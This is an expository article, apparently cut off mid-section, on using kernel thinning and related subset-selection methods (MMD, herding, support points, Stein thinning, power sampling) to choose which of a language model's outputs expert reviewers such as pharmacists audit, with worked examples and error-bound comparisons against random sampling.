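# Kernel thinning for choosing which language model outputs experts review

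## The problem of auditing many outputs with few expert hours

Kernel thinning picks a small subset of a large collection so that averages over the subset are close to averages over the whole. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021) developed it in *Kernel Thinning* to compress the output of statistical simulations. People who check a language model's work have a similar need, because the model can produce ten thousand answers while the pharmacist or lawyer who can tell a good answer from a bad one has time for perhaps a hundred. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used kernel thinning to choose which outputs experts read, so the case for it rests on the theory and on results for related methods.

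In an expert audit, people with professional training read some of a model's outputs and judge each against the standards of their field. Some deployments already depend on such audits. Utah, for example, allows the company Legion to use an AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate between physician and AI must be above 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, with a required agreement rate of 99%. After that, they review only a random sample each month.

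Most of the expense of expert review is reading time. For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations grade models' work on realistic tasks. Reviewing one deliverable took an expert 109 minutes on average, which the researchers priced at 86 dollars using median wages. They think that figure is probably too low for people with that much experience. Shorter items take less time to review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

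Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to grade outputs automatically, but they still recommend human graders. Their automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Graders built on later models may well do better, but finding out how far to trust one on a new task requires comparing its grades with expert judgements, so experts still have to read a set of outputs.

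### Ten thousand outputs, one hundred reviews

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It has collected 10,000 questions and sampled one answer to each. These 10,000 prompt-output pairs are the *pool* from which the hospital picks items for review. Its pharmacists can read 100 of them, and those 100 are the *audit set*. A *verdict* is a pharmacist's judgement of one output as a number, here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The *failure rate* is the average verdict over the distribution of interest, such as all the questions patients will send next year.

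At the pace of the GDPval graders, 100 reviews would take 182 hours and cost $8,600. Reviewing the whole pool would take about 18,000 hours, roughly nine years of full-time work for one person, and cost $860,000. Even at nine and a half minutes per item, the whole pool would take nearly 1,600 hours.

### Three things an auditor might want

"Which 100?" has no answer until the hospital decides what the audit is for.

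An auditor may want to estimate an average, such as how often a model fails. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the problem of estimating the average loss over a fixed pool when the tester can label only a small subset. A good method is one whose estimate has a small squared error, and random sampling is the baseline. An audit set that resembles the pool is a natural choice for estimating an average, because its average should be close to the pool's.

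The hospital may instead want to compare two versions of the model. The pharmacists then learn nothing about which is better from questions that both versions answer well, however typical those questions are. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) look for a subset of machine translation and summarization test items on which human judges would rank the models in the same order as on the full test set. They favour items where automatic scores differ between models or where the outputs themselves diverge. Such a set deliberately over-represents disagreement, so its raw failure rate would be a poor estimate of the pool's.

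An audit may also aim to list failures so that somebody can fix them. Kim and colleagues, for instance, used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers, including losing track of material spread over long papers and inflating minor issues. An auditor looking for problems wants suspicious outputs, so a sample that resembles the pool is a poor fit. If 8% of the pool fails, a perfectly representative sample of 100 contains 92 answers with nothing wrong. The worst failures are rarer still. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the severity of GPT-5's losses to human professionals, the experts rated about 3% catastrophic. If the same share held among the hospital's 800 failures, the pool would contain 24 catastrophic answers, and a random audit set of 100 would miss all of them nearly four times in five.

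Kernel thinning is a tool for estimating averages. It can help with the other two aims only indirectly.

### What random sampling already achieves

Any clever selection has to beat drawing 100 items out of a hat, and the hat is better than it looks. Let *p* be the failure rate and *m* the number of reviews. A single verdict is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself, and its variance is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *m* independent verdicts divides the variance by *m*. The standard error of the estimated failure rate, meaning the typical size of its miss, is therefore

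$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With a true failure rate of 8% and 100 reviews, the standard error is √(0.0736/100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, so about two audits in three will give an estimate between roughly 5% and 11%. The estimate is unbiased and requires no assumptions about the texts. The size of the pool hardly matters, since drawing without replacement from 10,000 items reduces the standard error by only 0.5% of its value. The pool is itself a sample of what patients ask, but with 10,000 questions this adds an error of only 0.27 points, as long as next year's questions resemble this year's.

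The standard error of a random audit shrinks only with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving the error of a 100-review audit takes 400 reviews. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 736, which would cost about $63,000 at GDPval's prices. Comparing two versions is even less precise. If a new version fails 6% of the time and the old one 8%, separate random audits of 100 outputs each give a difference with a standard error of 3.6 points, almost twice the improvement the hospital is trying to detect.

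Random sampling also does not use what the hospital knows about the pool before the review. Suppose 20% of the questions concern dosage, and the model fails on 32% of those but only 2% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 8%. A random audit set will contain 20 dosage questions, give or take 4, and when it contains too many, the estimated failure rate tends to be too high. Choosing exactly 20 dosage questions and 80 others, at random within each group, removes that source of error and reduces the standard error from 2.7 percentage points to 2.4.

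That is a modest gain given the sixteenfold difference in failure rates between the groups, and a reason to be cautious about promises of large savings from a representative subset. Matching removes only the part of the error that the matched features explain. Most of the variation here is between answers in the same group, and knowing that an answer is about dosage doesn't tell us whether it is wrong.

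### Kernels and the averages they protect

Sorting questions by topic is a crude way to judge which items are alike. A *kernel* is more flexible. It is a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that takes two items and returns a number, typically larger the more similar they are. It must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any items *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and any numbers *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, the sum of *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all *i* and *j* is never negative. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that under these conditions each item has a list of features, possibly infinitely long, such that *k*(*x*, *y*) is the inner product of the lists for *x* and *y*. The kernel gives this inner product directly, without anyone having to write out the lists.

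Every kernel comes with a *function space*. To build a function in it, choose some reference items *z*₁, *z*₂, … and weights *a*₁, *a*₂, …, and score any item *x* by its weighted similarity to them:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, k(z_j, x)$$

The space consists of all such functions and their limits. Each has a size, or norm, whose square is the sum of *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) over all pairs. The norm measures complexity, so a function that jumps between near-duplicates has a larger norm than one that changes gently between similar items.

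This gives a way to measure how badly a subset represents a pool. Take every function in the space with norm at most 1, compute its average over the pool and over the subset, and record the largest gap. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, call this the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j)\right|$$

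Here the *x*ᵢ are the *n* pool items and the *y*ⱼ are the *m* items in the subset. Searching through infinitely many functions sounds hopeless, but the answer needs only the kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

In words: the average similarity within the pool, plus the average similarity within the subset, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

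A pool of four answers is small enough to work through by hand. Answers A and B concern dosage, and C and D concern side effects. The kernel is 1 for an answer paired with itself, 0.5 for two different answers on the same topic, and 0 for answers on different topics. Of the 16 ordered pairs in the pool, four score 1, four score 0.5 and eight score 0, so the average is 6/16 = 0.375. The next step is to choose two answers to represent the four.

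| Subset | Within pool | Within subset | Between | MMD² | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.61 |

The subset with one answer from each topic has the lower MMD. A and B are partly redundant, so a subset containing both has high internal similarity.

Matching the distribution here means making the MMD between the audit set and the pool small. If the verdict, as a function *v* of the item, belongs to the kernel's function space, then the pool's failure rate and the audit set's failure rate differ by at most the MMD multiplied by the norm of *v*. A small MMD therefore keeps the audit set's average close to the pool's for every function in the space with a small norm, including functions the auditor never thought of. It gives no guarantee for functions outside the space, and only a weak one for functions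 in it with a very large norm.

This goes wrong in the toy pool if the kernel is changed to score any two answers on the same topic as 1. The subset of A and C then has an MMD of exactly zero, which means a perfect match with the pool under this kernel. Suppose, however, that B gives a dose ten times too high and the other three answers are fine. The pool's failure rate is 25%, but the subset's is 0%. The MMD misses this difference because the new kernel can express only functions that treat all dosage answers alike, and the correct verdict is not the same for all of them.

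Gretton and colleagues give a less artificial example. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. With richer kernels, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This only partly solves the auditor's problem, because under such a kernel 100 items can never exactly match a pool of 10,000 distinct items. How much the remaining discrepancy matters depends on how complex the pharmacists' verdict is, as measured by that kernel. For text, the result depends mostly on the choice of kernel.

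### Borrowed from simulation

Thinning means selecting a subset of existing draws to represent all of them. The practice comes from fields where producing draws takes little computation compared with using them. *Optimal Thinning of MCMC Output* (Riabiz, Chen and colleagues, 2022) started from a problem in heart modelling. The researchers had a model of calcium signalling in heart cells with 38 uncertain parameters, and ran a Markov chain sampler for four million steps to find which parameter values were plausible. They then needed to feed those values into a model of the whole heart, where one simulation can take thousands of CPU hours. They couldn't run that simulation four million times, so they looked for a few hundred settings or fewer that would represent the rest.

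The traditional remedy is to keep every hundredth or thousandth draw. Dwivedi and Mackey point out that cutting *n* draws to √*n* this way raises the error from the order of 1/√*n* to the order of 1/√√*n*. Kernel thinning also keeps √*n* draws, but its error, measured by MMD, is close to that of all *n*. In the hospital's case, 100 is the square root of 10,000, so these rates give 1/10 for ordinary thinning and 1/100 for the full pool. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large when each item has many dimensions.

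Pharmacist reviews, like runs of the organ simulation, take too long to do for more than a few items, but the hospital wants the average verdict over many. The selection uses only the items themselves, so the hospital can finish it before paying for any reviews.

Two features of the original setting do not carry over so easily to expert review. A deterministic simulation gives the same number every time it runs with the same settings, but two experts may well disagree about the same output, as the GDPval graders did in 29% of cases, and no choice of items removes that noise. The heart model's settings are also lists of 38 numbers, and nearby settings can reasonably be expected to give similar results. Two answers about the same drug, however, can differ by one decimal point, look nearly identical to a computer, and receive opposite verdicts.

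## How kernel thinning selects a subset

Kernel thinning works in two stages, which Dwivedi and Mackey call KT-SPLIT and KT-SWAP. KT-SPLIT repeatedly divides the pool into halves with nearly the same averages, until only small candidate sets remain. KT-SWAP picks the best candidate set and improves it by swapping items in and out.

### Balanced halving

Suppose we want to keep four of the numbers 1 to 8 without changing their mean, which is 4.5. We can go through the numbers in pairs, keep one from each pair, and track whether the kept numbers have a larger or smaller total than the ones set aside.

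| Pair | Kept | Set aside | Kept total minus set-aside total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 7, 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

For example, the numbers 1 to 8 can be split into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), with one number kept from each. Keeping 1 makes the kept total one lower than the total left out, so the next choice is the larger number, 4. The two totals are then equal, so either number in the third pair will do. If 5 is kept, keeping 8 from the last pair makes the totals equal again. The numbers 1, 4, 5 and 8 have a mean of 4.5, and so do the four left out.

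A random draw of four numbers would typically miss the mean by 0.87. Tossing a coin within each pair reduces the typical error to 0.25, and balancing removes the rest. So most of the gain here comes from the pairing, which works well because the numbers happen to arrive in order. Kernel thinning pairs items in the order they arrive and doesn't search for similar partners. Its guarantees hold for any order the auditor fixes beforehand, but they are tighter when paired items are alike, so it makes sense to sort the pool first to put similar answers next to each other.

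A text isn't a number, so there is no single total to keep level. Kernel halving, which is one round of this procedure with a kernel, tracks an imbalance function instead:

$$g(x) = \sum_{z\ \text{set aside}} k(z,x) \;-\; \sum_{z\ \text{kept}} k(z,x)$$

This is the total similarity of *x* to the items set aside so far, minus its total similarity to the items kept. When the next pair *x* and *x*′ arrives, a larger value of *g* at *x* means that the kept half is shorter of items like *x* than of items like *x*′. The algorithm therefore favours *x*, keeping it with probability

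$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{g(x)-g(x')}{a}\right)$$

where any value below 0 counts as 0 and any value above 1 counts as 1. The threshold *a* controls how strongly the algorithm corrects an imbalance. A small threshold makes it nearly deterministic, and a large one makes each choice close to a coin toss. Dwivedi and Mackey adapted this rule from a "self-balancing walk" that Alweiss and colleagues had devised for ordinary vectors.

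The correction is weaker than the table suggests. *Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version with a simple formula for the threshold. For the numbers 1 to 8, with the kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the threshold is about 5.6. After keeping 1, the algorithm would keep 4 with a probability of only 59%. But the correction grows with the imbalance and has a large effect over many pairs. With the numbers 1 to 10,000, tossing a coin for each of the 5,000 pairs would typically leave the two totals about 71 apart. The balancing rule keeps the gap at around 2.5.

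The randomness in each choice makes the kept half right on average for every function in the kernel's space, and it makes large misses rare. Deterministic rules that always keep the item that reduces the imbalance often do well in practice, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for them. The norm of the imbalance *g*, divided by the number of items processed, is the MMD between the kept half and all of those items. Holding *g* near zero therefore keeps the kept half's average close to the full average for all low-norm functions at once.

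### From halves to an audit set

KT-SPLIT keeps both halves and splits each one again, for as many rounds as the auditor wants. Seven rounds divide the pool into 128 candidate sets, with every item (apart from a few leftovers) in one of them. Each round adds error roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items it leaves in each set. Leaving logarithms aside, the last round accounts for about three quarters of the total squared error, and the early rounds add almost none.

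Repeated halving can't produce a subset of every size. Starting from 10,000 items, six rounds leave 156 and seven leave 78. A hospital that wants exactly 100 could draw 6,400 of the items at random and halve them six times. The random draw adds an error of about 0.2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is small compared with the 2.7-point error from auditing 100 items chosen at random.

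KT-SWAP then adds an ordinary candidate to the list, such as a random sample of the same size, and selects the candidate with the lowest MMD to the full input. It goes through that set one position at a time, trying every item in the pool at each position and keeping the one that gives the lowest MMD. Because the ordinary sample was a candidate, the final set cannot have a higher MMD than that sample.

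In the small example, the set 1, 4, 5, 8 has the same mean as the pool, but the mean of its squares is 26.5 instead of 25.5. Suppose the auditor wants to match both averages and uses the kernel (1 + *xy*)² for swapping, which covers functions of *x* and *x*². The MMD starts at 1. Replacing 4 with 3 reduces it to 0.83 but moves the mean to 4.25, and no swap at the remaining positions helps. The published algorithm stops after this pass. A second pass would replace 1 with 2, giving 2, 3, 5, 8, which matches the pool on both averages and has an MMD of zero. For a set of 100, extra passes take little computing time and may be worth trying.

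As written, the swap step can put the same item in the subset twice, so an auditor should restrict swaps to items not already in it. Choosing the best candidate subset and then making swaps also gives items unequal and unknown chances of selection, which makes it harder to calculate an error bar for the failure rate.

Splitting and swapping can also use different kernels. In the original version, KT-SPLIT uses a "square-root" kernel, which gives the target kernel when multiplied by itself and integrated over all points. For a Gaussian kernel, the square root is another Gaussian, narrower by a factor of √2. A kernel for texts may have no convenient square root. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2022), showed that splitting with the target kernel itself also comes with a guarantee, which makes the method easier to apply to text.

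### The guarantee at 100 reviews

Under Dwivedi and Mackey's rates, the hospital can expect an MMD of order *n*^(−1/2), or 0.01, compared with 0.1 for 100 random draws. No method that uses only *n* draws can do better than *n*^(−1/2) on every distribution, since the draws themselves differ from the distribution by about that much.

A tenfold gain would help the hospital a lot, but the factors left out of the rates are large at this scale. For data in a bounded region, the logarithmic factor is √(log *n*), which is about 3 for a pool of 10,000. For data with exponential tails in *d* dimensions, it includes (log *n*)^((*d*+1)/2), which is about 200,000 for the same pool in ten dimensions. The constants are also large. Even in the easiest case, one-dimensional data and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the 2021 theorem's 90% confidence bound on the MMD is above 10 when 6,400 points are thinned to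 100. The MMD between any two distributions under that kernel is at most 1.41, so the bound is of no use to the auditor.

Bounds for a single function are much tighter. Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Distribution Compression in Near-Linear Time*, restate one from the follow-up work on generalized kernel thinning. Fix a function with norm 1, and a kernel that gives every item a similarity of 1 to itself. After splitting, the error in that function's average has a spread of at most

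$$\frac{2}{m\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{\log\frac{6m\log_2(n/m)}{\delta}}$$

except with probability *δ*/2. The spread plays the role of a standard deviation. With *n* = 10,000, *m* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1 it is 0.038, and the matching bound for random sampling is 0.1. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula at all.

The apparent gain of a factor of 2.7 comes from comparing with 0.1, the worst case for random sampling. A failure rate of 8% is far from that worst case, and the hospital's random audit has a standard error of 0.027. To compare the two methods, the hospital would need to know the norm of the pharmacists' verdict. A verdict with norm *N* can change by at most *N*√(2 − 2*s*) between two items with similarity *s*. The verdict changes by 1 between a failing answer and an acceptable one, so if their similarity is 0.5, the norm is at least 1 and the guaranteed spread is at least 0.038.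 If they are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.98, the norm is at least 5 and the guaranteed spread is at least 0.19. Kernel thinning may still beat random sampling on such a pool, but this bound can't establish that it will.

### When no subset can do much better

Software usually represents a text as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. That is a hard setting for any method of this kind. Phillips and Tai (2018), in *Near-Optimal Coresets of Kernel Density Estimates*, prove a lower bound for a broad class of kernels that depend only on distance, including the Gaussian. For some pools in *d* dimensions, and leaving constants aside, every subset of size *m* has an error of at least

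$$\min\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{m},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

With *m* = 100 and *d* = 4, the minimum is 0.02, which allows a fivefold gain over random sampling's 0.1. With *d* = 2,500, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.1, the same as random sampling. The possible gain disappears once the number of dimensions reaches the number of reviews.

The proof uses pools made of widely separated groups, where the points within a group are all the same distance apart. No matter which half of a group the subset contains, none of the chosen points are close to the other half. Weighting the chosen points doesn't fix this.

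A simpler case makes the same point. Suppose every pair of different answers in the hospital's pool has the same similarity, *s*. Then every subset of 100 has the same squared MMD,

$$(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{100}-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)$$

which for *s* = 0 gives an MMD of 0.0995. Kernel thinning, random sampling and simply taking the first 100 answers all come out equal, because no answer can stand in for any other better than the rest can. A very narrow Gaussian kernel turns almost any pool of distinct texts into this case, since it rates every text as unlike all the others.

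Real pools are usually more repetitive. Many patients ask whether they can drink alcohol with their antibiotics, and the answers are much alike. Carrell and colleagues turn this repetition into a guarantee that depends on the *rank* of the kernel matrix, the 10,000-by-10,000 table of similarities between pool items. A rank of *r* means that *r* underlying features account for all the similarities, however many numbers the embedding contains. For matrices that only approximately have rank *r*, their main theorem gives

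$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \le \nu^2\left(e^2 r + e\log\frac{1}{\delta'}\right) + \lambda_{r+1}\left(\frac1m-\frac1n\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*/2 − *δ*′. Here *ν* is the spread of the thinning method for a single function, as above, and *λ*ᵣ₊₁ is the matrix's (*r* + 1)th largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest feature left out.

The table below gives bounds for an audit set of 100, using the paper's own constants and setting *δ* and *δ*′ to 0.1. It assumes a self-similarity of 1 and no left-out features. The bounds hold with a probability of at least 85%. Repeated kernel halving is close to KT-SPLIT. Carrell and colleagues introduce Gram-Schmidt Thinning, which is slower but has a smaller constant.

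| Rank | Repeated kernel halving | Gram-Schmidt Thinning | Random sampling, same theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.24 |

The theorem's bounds are loose for every method, including random sampling, whose typical MMD is at most 0.1 at any rank. The bound for repeated kernel halving doesn't show any gain over random sampling's typical error, even at rank one. It would fall below that error only with a little over 200 reviews at rank one, or about 750 at rank five. The bound for Gram-Schmidt Thinning stays under 0.1 up to rank nine.

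Even nine may be optimistic for a pool of texts, because of the eigenvalue term. The eigenvalues of the hospital's matrix add up to 10,000, so they average 1. If the strongest left-out feature has an eigenvalue of 1, that term alone adds as much error as a random sample would have if all the items were completely dissimilar. The rank in the bound therefore has to cover nearly every feature with an eigenvalue near 1 or above, and a varied collection of medical answers could easily have dozens of these features.

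### Measuring the match instead of assuming it

Kernel thinning may still perform well with 100 items, because worst-case bounds often overstate the error by a wide margin. The hospital doesn't need to rely on these bounds, since it can compute the MMD between its audit set and its pool from the kernel values before any pharmacist reads an answer.

It can also compute what random sampling would achieve. Carrell and colleagues give an exact formula for the average squared MMD of a random subset:

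$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{n-m}{n-1}\left(\bar k_{\text{self}}-\bar k_{\text{pool}}\right)$$

The last factor is the average similarity of an item to itself, minus the average similarity over all pairs in the pool. In the earlier toy pool of four answers, these averages were 1 and 0.375. A random pair of answers therefore has an average squared MMD of 0.21, whose square root is 0.46. The balanced choice of one answer from each topic had an MMD of 0.35.

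Suppose the average similarity over the hospital's pool is 0.3. A random audit set then has a typical MMD of 0.083. If the thinned set has an MMD of 0.03, it matches the pool much better than a typical random set, at least for the functions this kernel covers. If its MMD is 0.08, random sampling would be about as good and would give a simpler error bar. Both MMDs must be computed with the same kernel. A kernel that rates all texts as nearly identical makes every MMD small, so a low MMD alone doesn't show that the selection is good.

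### Herding, MMD-critic and support points

Kernel herding is the best-known alternative. Chen, Welling and Smola introduced it in 2010. It builds the subset one item at a time, always adding the item that brings the subset's MMD to the pool down the most. On the numbers 1 to 8 with the kernel *xy*, it picks 4 and 5, then 3 and 6. These have the right mean but are all from the middle, since nothing in that kernel rewards spread. Herding can stop at any number, so it can deliver exactly 100 items, and its first 50 picks form a usable smaller audit set if the money runs out. The theory is weaker. As Phillips and Tai recount, the original analysis gave an error proportional to 1/*m*, divided by the radius of a certain ball around the pool's average. Bach and colleagues later showed that for a continuous distribution this radius can be arbitrarily small. For kernels such as the Gaussian, Dwivedi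 and Mackey report that the best known guarantee has the same rate as random sampling. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still places herding among the methods that perform strongly in experiments without a proof that they beat random selection, so it deserves a place in any comparison on a real pool.<br>

MMD-critic, which Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo published in 2016, also minimises MMD greedily. They designed it to help people understand a dataset by showing them typical examples and "criticisms", which are items that the typical examples represent poorly. An auditor might find the criticisms useful as a separate list, but adding them to the audit set would make it match the pool less closely. The method's guarantee requires a non-negative kernel whose matrix has a strongly dominant diagonal. It also includes a term equal to the pool's average similarity divided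 by *e*, which doesn't shrink as the subset grows. With an average similarity of 0.1, this term alone allows an MMD of 0.19, about twice the typical figure for 100 random items.

Simon Mak and Roshan Joseph (2018) introduced support points, which are chosen to minimise the *energy distance*. This is twice the average distance between the subset and the pool, minus the average distance within each. *Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) notes that the energy distance is equivalent to an MMD with a particular kernel, so the method belongs to the same family. One advantage is that the auditor has no kernel width to set. Mak and Joseph proved that the best possible set of √*n* points beats random sampling's rate, but not that their procedures find it. Their procedures also move points freely through embedding space, so the hospital would have to replace each point with the nearest real answer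 for a pharmacist to read, and would lose some of the match. Kernel thinning avoids this because it only selects items from the pool.

### Running time

Kernel thinning compares every item with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the pool size. Shetty and colleagues took 20 minutes to thin 65,000 points in ten dimensions on a single processor core. By the same scaling, 10,000 points would take about half a minute. Embeddings with thousands of numbers would take longer, but still trivial time next to 182 hours of expert reading. Gram-Schmidt Thinning's running time grows with the cube of the pool size, which means on the order of a trillion steps for 10,000 items.

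Kernel thinning is slow on large pools. Shetty and colleagues needed more than a day to thin 250,000 points in 100 dimensions, and a busy service can produce that many answers in an afternoon. Their faster method, Compress, divides the pool into four parts, runs recursively on each part, joins the four results and halves the combined set. With 16 items, for example, it starts from four groups of four. Each group is halved to two items, the four pairs together make eight, and a final halving leaves four, the square root of 16. Most comparisons are within small groups, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the pool.

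The extra halvings reduce accuracy somewhat. Compress++ recovers most of the lost accuracy by stopping the fast stage early, at several times the final size, and passing the remaining items to a slower and more accurate thinning method. Shetty and colleagues prove that, with enough oversampling, this raises the guaranteed MMD error by at most a factor of four compared with the accurate method on the intermediate set. In their experiments the loss was far smaller, and the results matched or nearly matched full kernel thinning. The 250,000-point job took less than an hour. The same procedure cut the running time of kernel herding from more than 11 hours to 14 minutes. In low dimensions it also produced more accurate subsets than herding alone, which Shetty and colleagues could not explain.

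For a pool of 10,000, the hospital can run the full method several times with different kernels and orderings of the pool, and compare each result with random sampling under the same kernel.

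## Stein thinning and draws from Markov chains

Kernel thinning makes the audit set resemble the 10,000 items the hospital collected, so if those items misrepresent what the model does, the audit set will too. Statisticians who work with Markov chains often face this problem, and Riabiz and colleagues developed Stein thinning to deal with it. Stein thinning builds the subset greedily, comparing it with a target distribution through the gradient of that distribution's log density, so it can be used even when the pool is biased.

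### Early draws and repeated draws

A Markov chain is a sequence of random draws in which each draw depends on the past only through the draw just before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo builds a chain whose draws follow a chosen target distribution in the long run. It is useful when we can compute the target's density up to an unknown constant factor but cannot draw from the target directly.

A chain's early draws reflect its starting point more than the target. *Post-Processing of MCMC* (South, Riabiz and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to discard an initial stretch called the burn-in. Deciding how much to discard is hard. A common diagnostic compares the spread of draws across several chains with the spread within each, and the current standard is a ratio below 1.01. A chain can pass this test without having converged. In one of Riabiz and colleagues' examples, a four-parameter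 model of an oscillating enzyme reaction, chains of two million steps never passed the test. Another diagnostic typically removed about half of the draws.

The problem with later draws is that each one resembles the one before it. Often it is an exact repeat, because many samplers record the current state again when they reject a proposed move. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.98, and the correlation falls geometrically as draws get further apart, 10,000 draws estimate an average about as precisely as 101 independent ones.

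Ordinary sampling from a language model has neither fault. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that picking each token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's next-token probabilities gives a direct draw from its distribution over whole texts. Every answer starts afresh, so there is no burn-in. If the hospital's pool contains ten near-identical answers about alcohol and antibiotics, that is because ten patients asked that question.

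### Power sampling

Markov chains do arise when someone wants texts from a distribution other than the model's own. Karan and Du use one to sample from a *power distribution*, which raises the probability *p*(*x*) of each complete text to a power *α* above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours texts that are already likely under the model. In their experiments on maths, coding and science questions, it brought the performance of base models, with no further training, close to that of models trained with reinforcement learning.

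Lowering the sampling temperature looks similar but gives a different distribution. Suppose a model has one possible answer that begins with "yes", with probability 0.4, and three that begin with "no", with probability 0.2 each. With *α* = 2, the power distribution gives "yes" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "no" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the answer begins with "yes" 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first word, 0.4 and 0.6, and produces "yes" only 31% of the time.

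To sample exactly from the power distribution, one would have to add up the powers of the probabilities of all possible texts, which is hopeless. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm instead. It cuts the current text at a random position, writes a new ending, and then decides whether to keep the result. If the model itself writes the new ending at its normal temperature, the sampler accepts the new text *x*′ in place of *x* with probability

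$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}$$

At *α* = 4, a new text half as likely as the old one has a one in eight chance of being accepted. Karan and Du instead draw their proposals from a low-temperature version of the model and correct the formula to match. They also build the text in blocks and run a short chain after adding each block.

These chains can be very slow to reach their target. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, observe that a few early choices, such as the method of proof, determine most of the later text, and that random cuts rarely reopen them. With their settings, a text of 3,072 tokens grows in 16 blocks, with ten proposals after each. If the decisive choice falls at the tenth token, on average fewer than two of the 160 proposals cut early enough to change it. They instead cut where the model's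 uncertainty about the next token jumps. They prove, in an idealised model of reasoning, that the number of steps needed then grows with the number of decisions in the text, whereas with random cuts it can grow with the text's length. Cutting at these jumps raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of maths problems from 67.4% to 71.9%.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate on uncertain positions. Their sampler runs up to 12.6 times faster than the standard one but follows the power distribution only approximately. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs chains at a high and a low power in parallel and swaps states between them. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes two samplers that don't use a chain. One estimates the next-token probabilities from sampled continuations, and the other keeps a weighted population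 of partial texts. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), the existing samplers behave like a search for likely texts and changing *α* hardly affects them, so their gains can't be attributed to the power distribution.

Outputs from such a sampler usually don't need correcting before an auditor picks an audit set. If the hospital's service runs a short chain for each question and sends the patient the final text, the pharmacists should review that text, even though it comes from an unfinished chain. Correcting the pool towards the exact power distribution would make it less like what patients see. Correction makes sense when the pool holds many successive states of one chain, or when somebody ran the chain to find rare outputs.

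### The Stein kernel

To match a target instead of a pool, we could put the target in the pool's place in the formula for the MMD. The formula would then need the kernel's average under the target, which is exactly the kind of average nobody can compute. Stein's method avoids this by constructing functions whose average under the target must be zero. In one dimension, take a density *p* and any smooth function *g* that fades out fast enough at both ends. Since the derivative of log *p* is *p*′/*p*,

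$$\int \left[g'(x)+g(x)\,(\log p)'(x)\right]p(x)\,dx=\int (g\,p)'(x)\,dx=0$$

Applying the same operation to both arguments of an ordinary kernel *k* gives the *Stein kernel*:

$$k_p(x,y)=\nabla_x\!\cdot\!\nabla_y k+\nabla_x k\cdot s(y)+\nabla_y k\cdot s(x)+k\,s(x)\cdot s(y)$$

Here *k* is short for *k*(*x*, *y*), and *s*(*x*) is the gradient of log *p* at *x*, which points in the direction where the target's density rises fastest. An unknown constant multiplying *p* has no effect on this gradient. The average of the Stein kernel under the target is zero, so two of the three terms in the squared MMD vanish and only the average within the subset remains:

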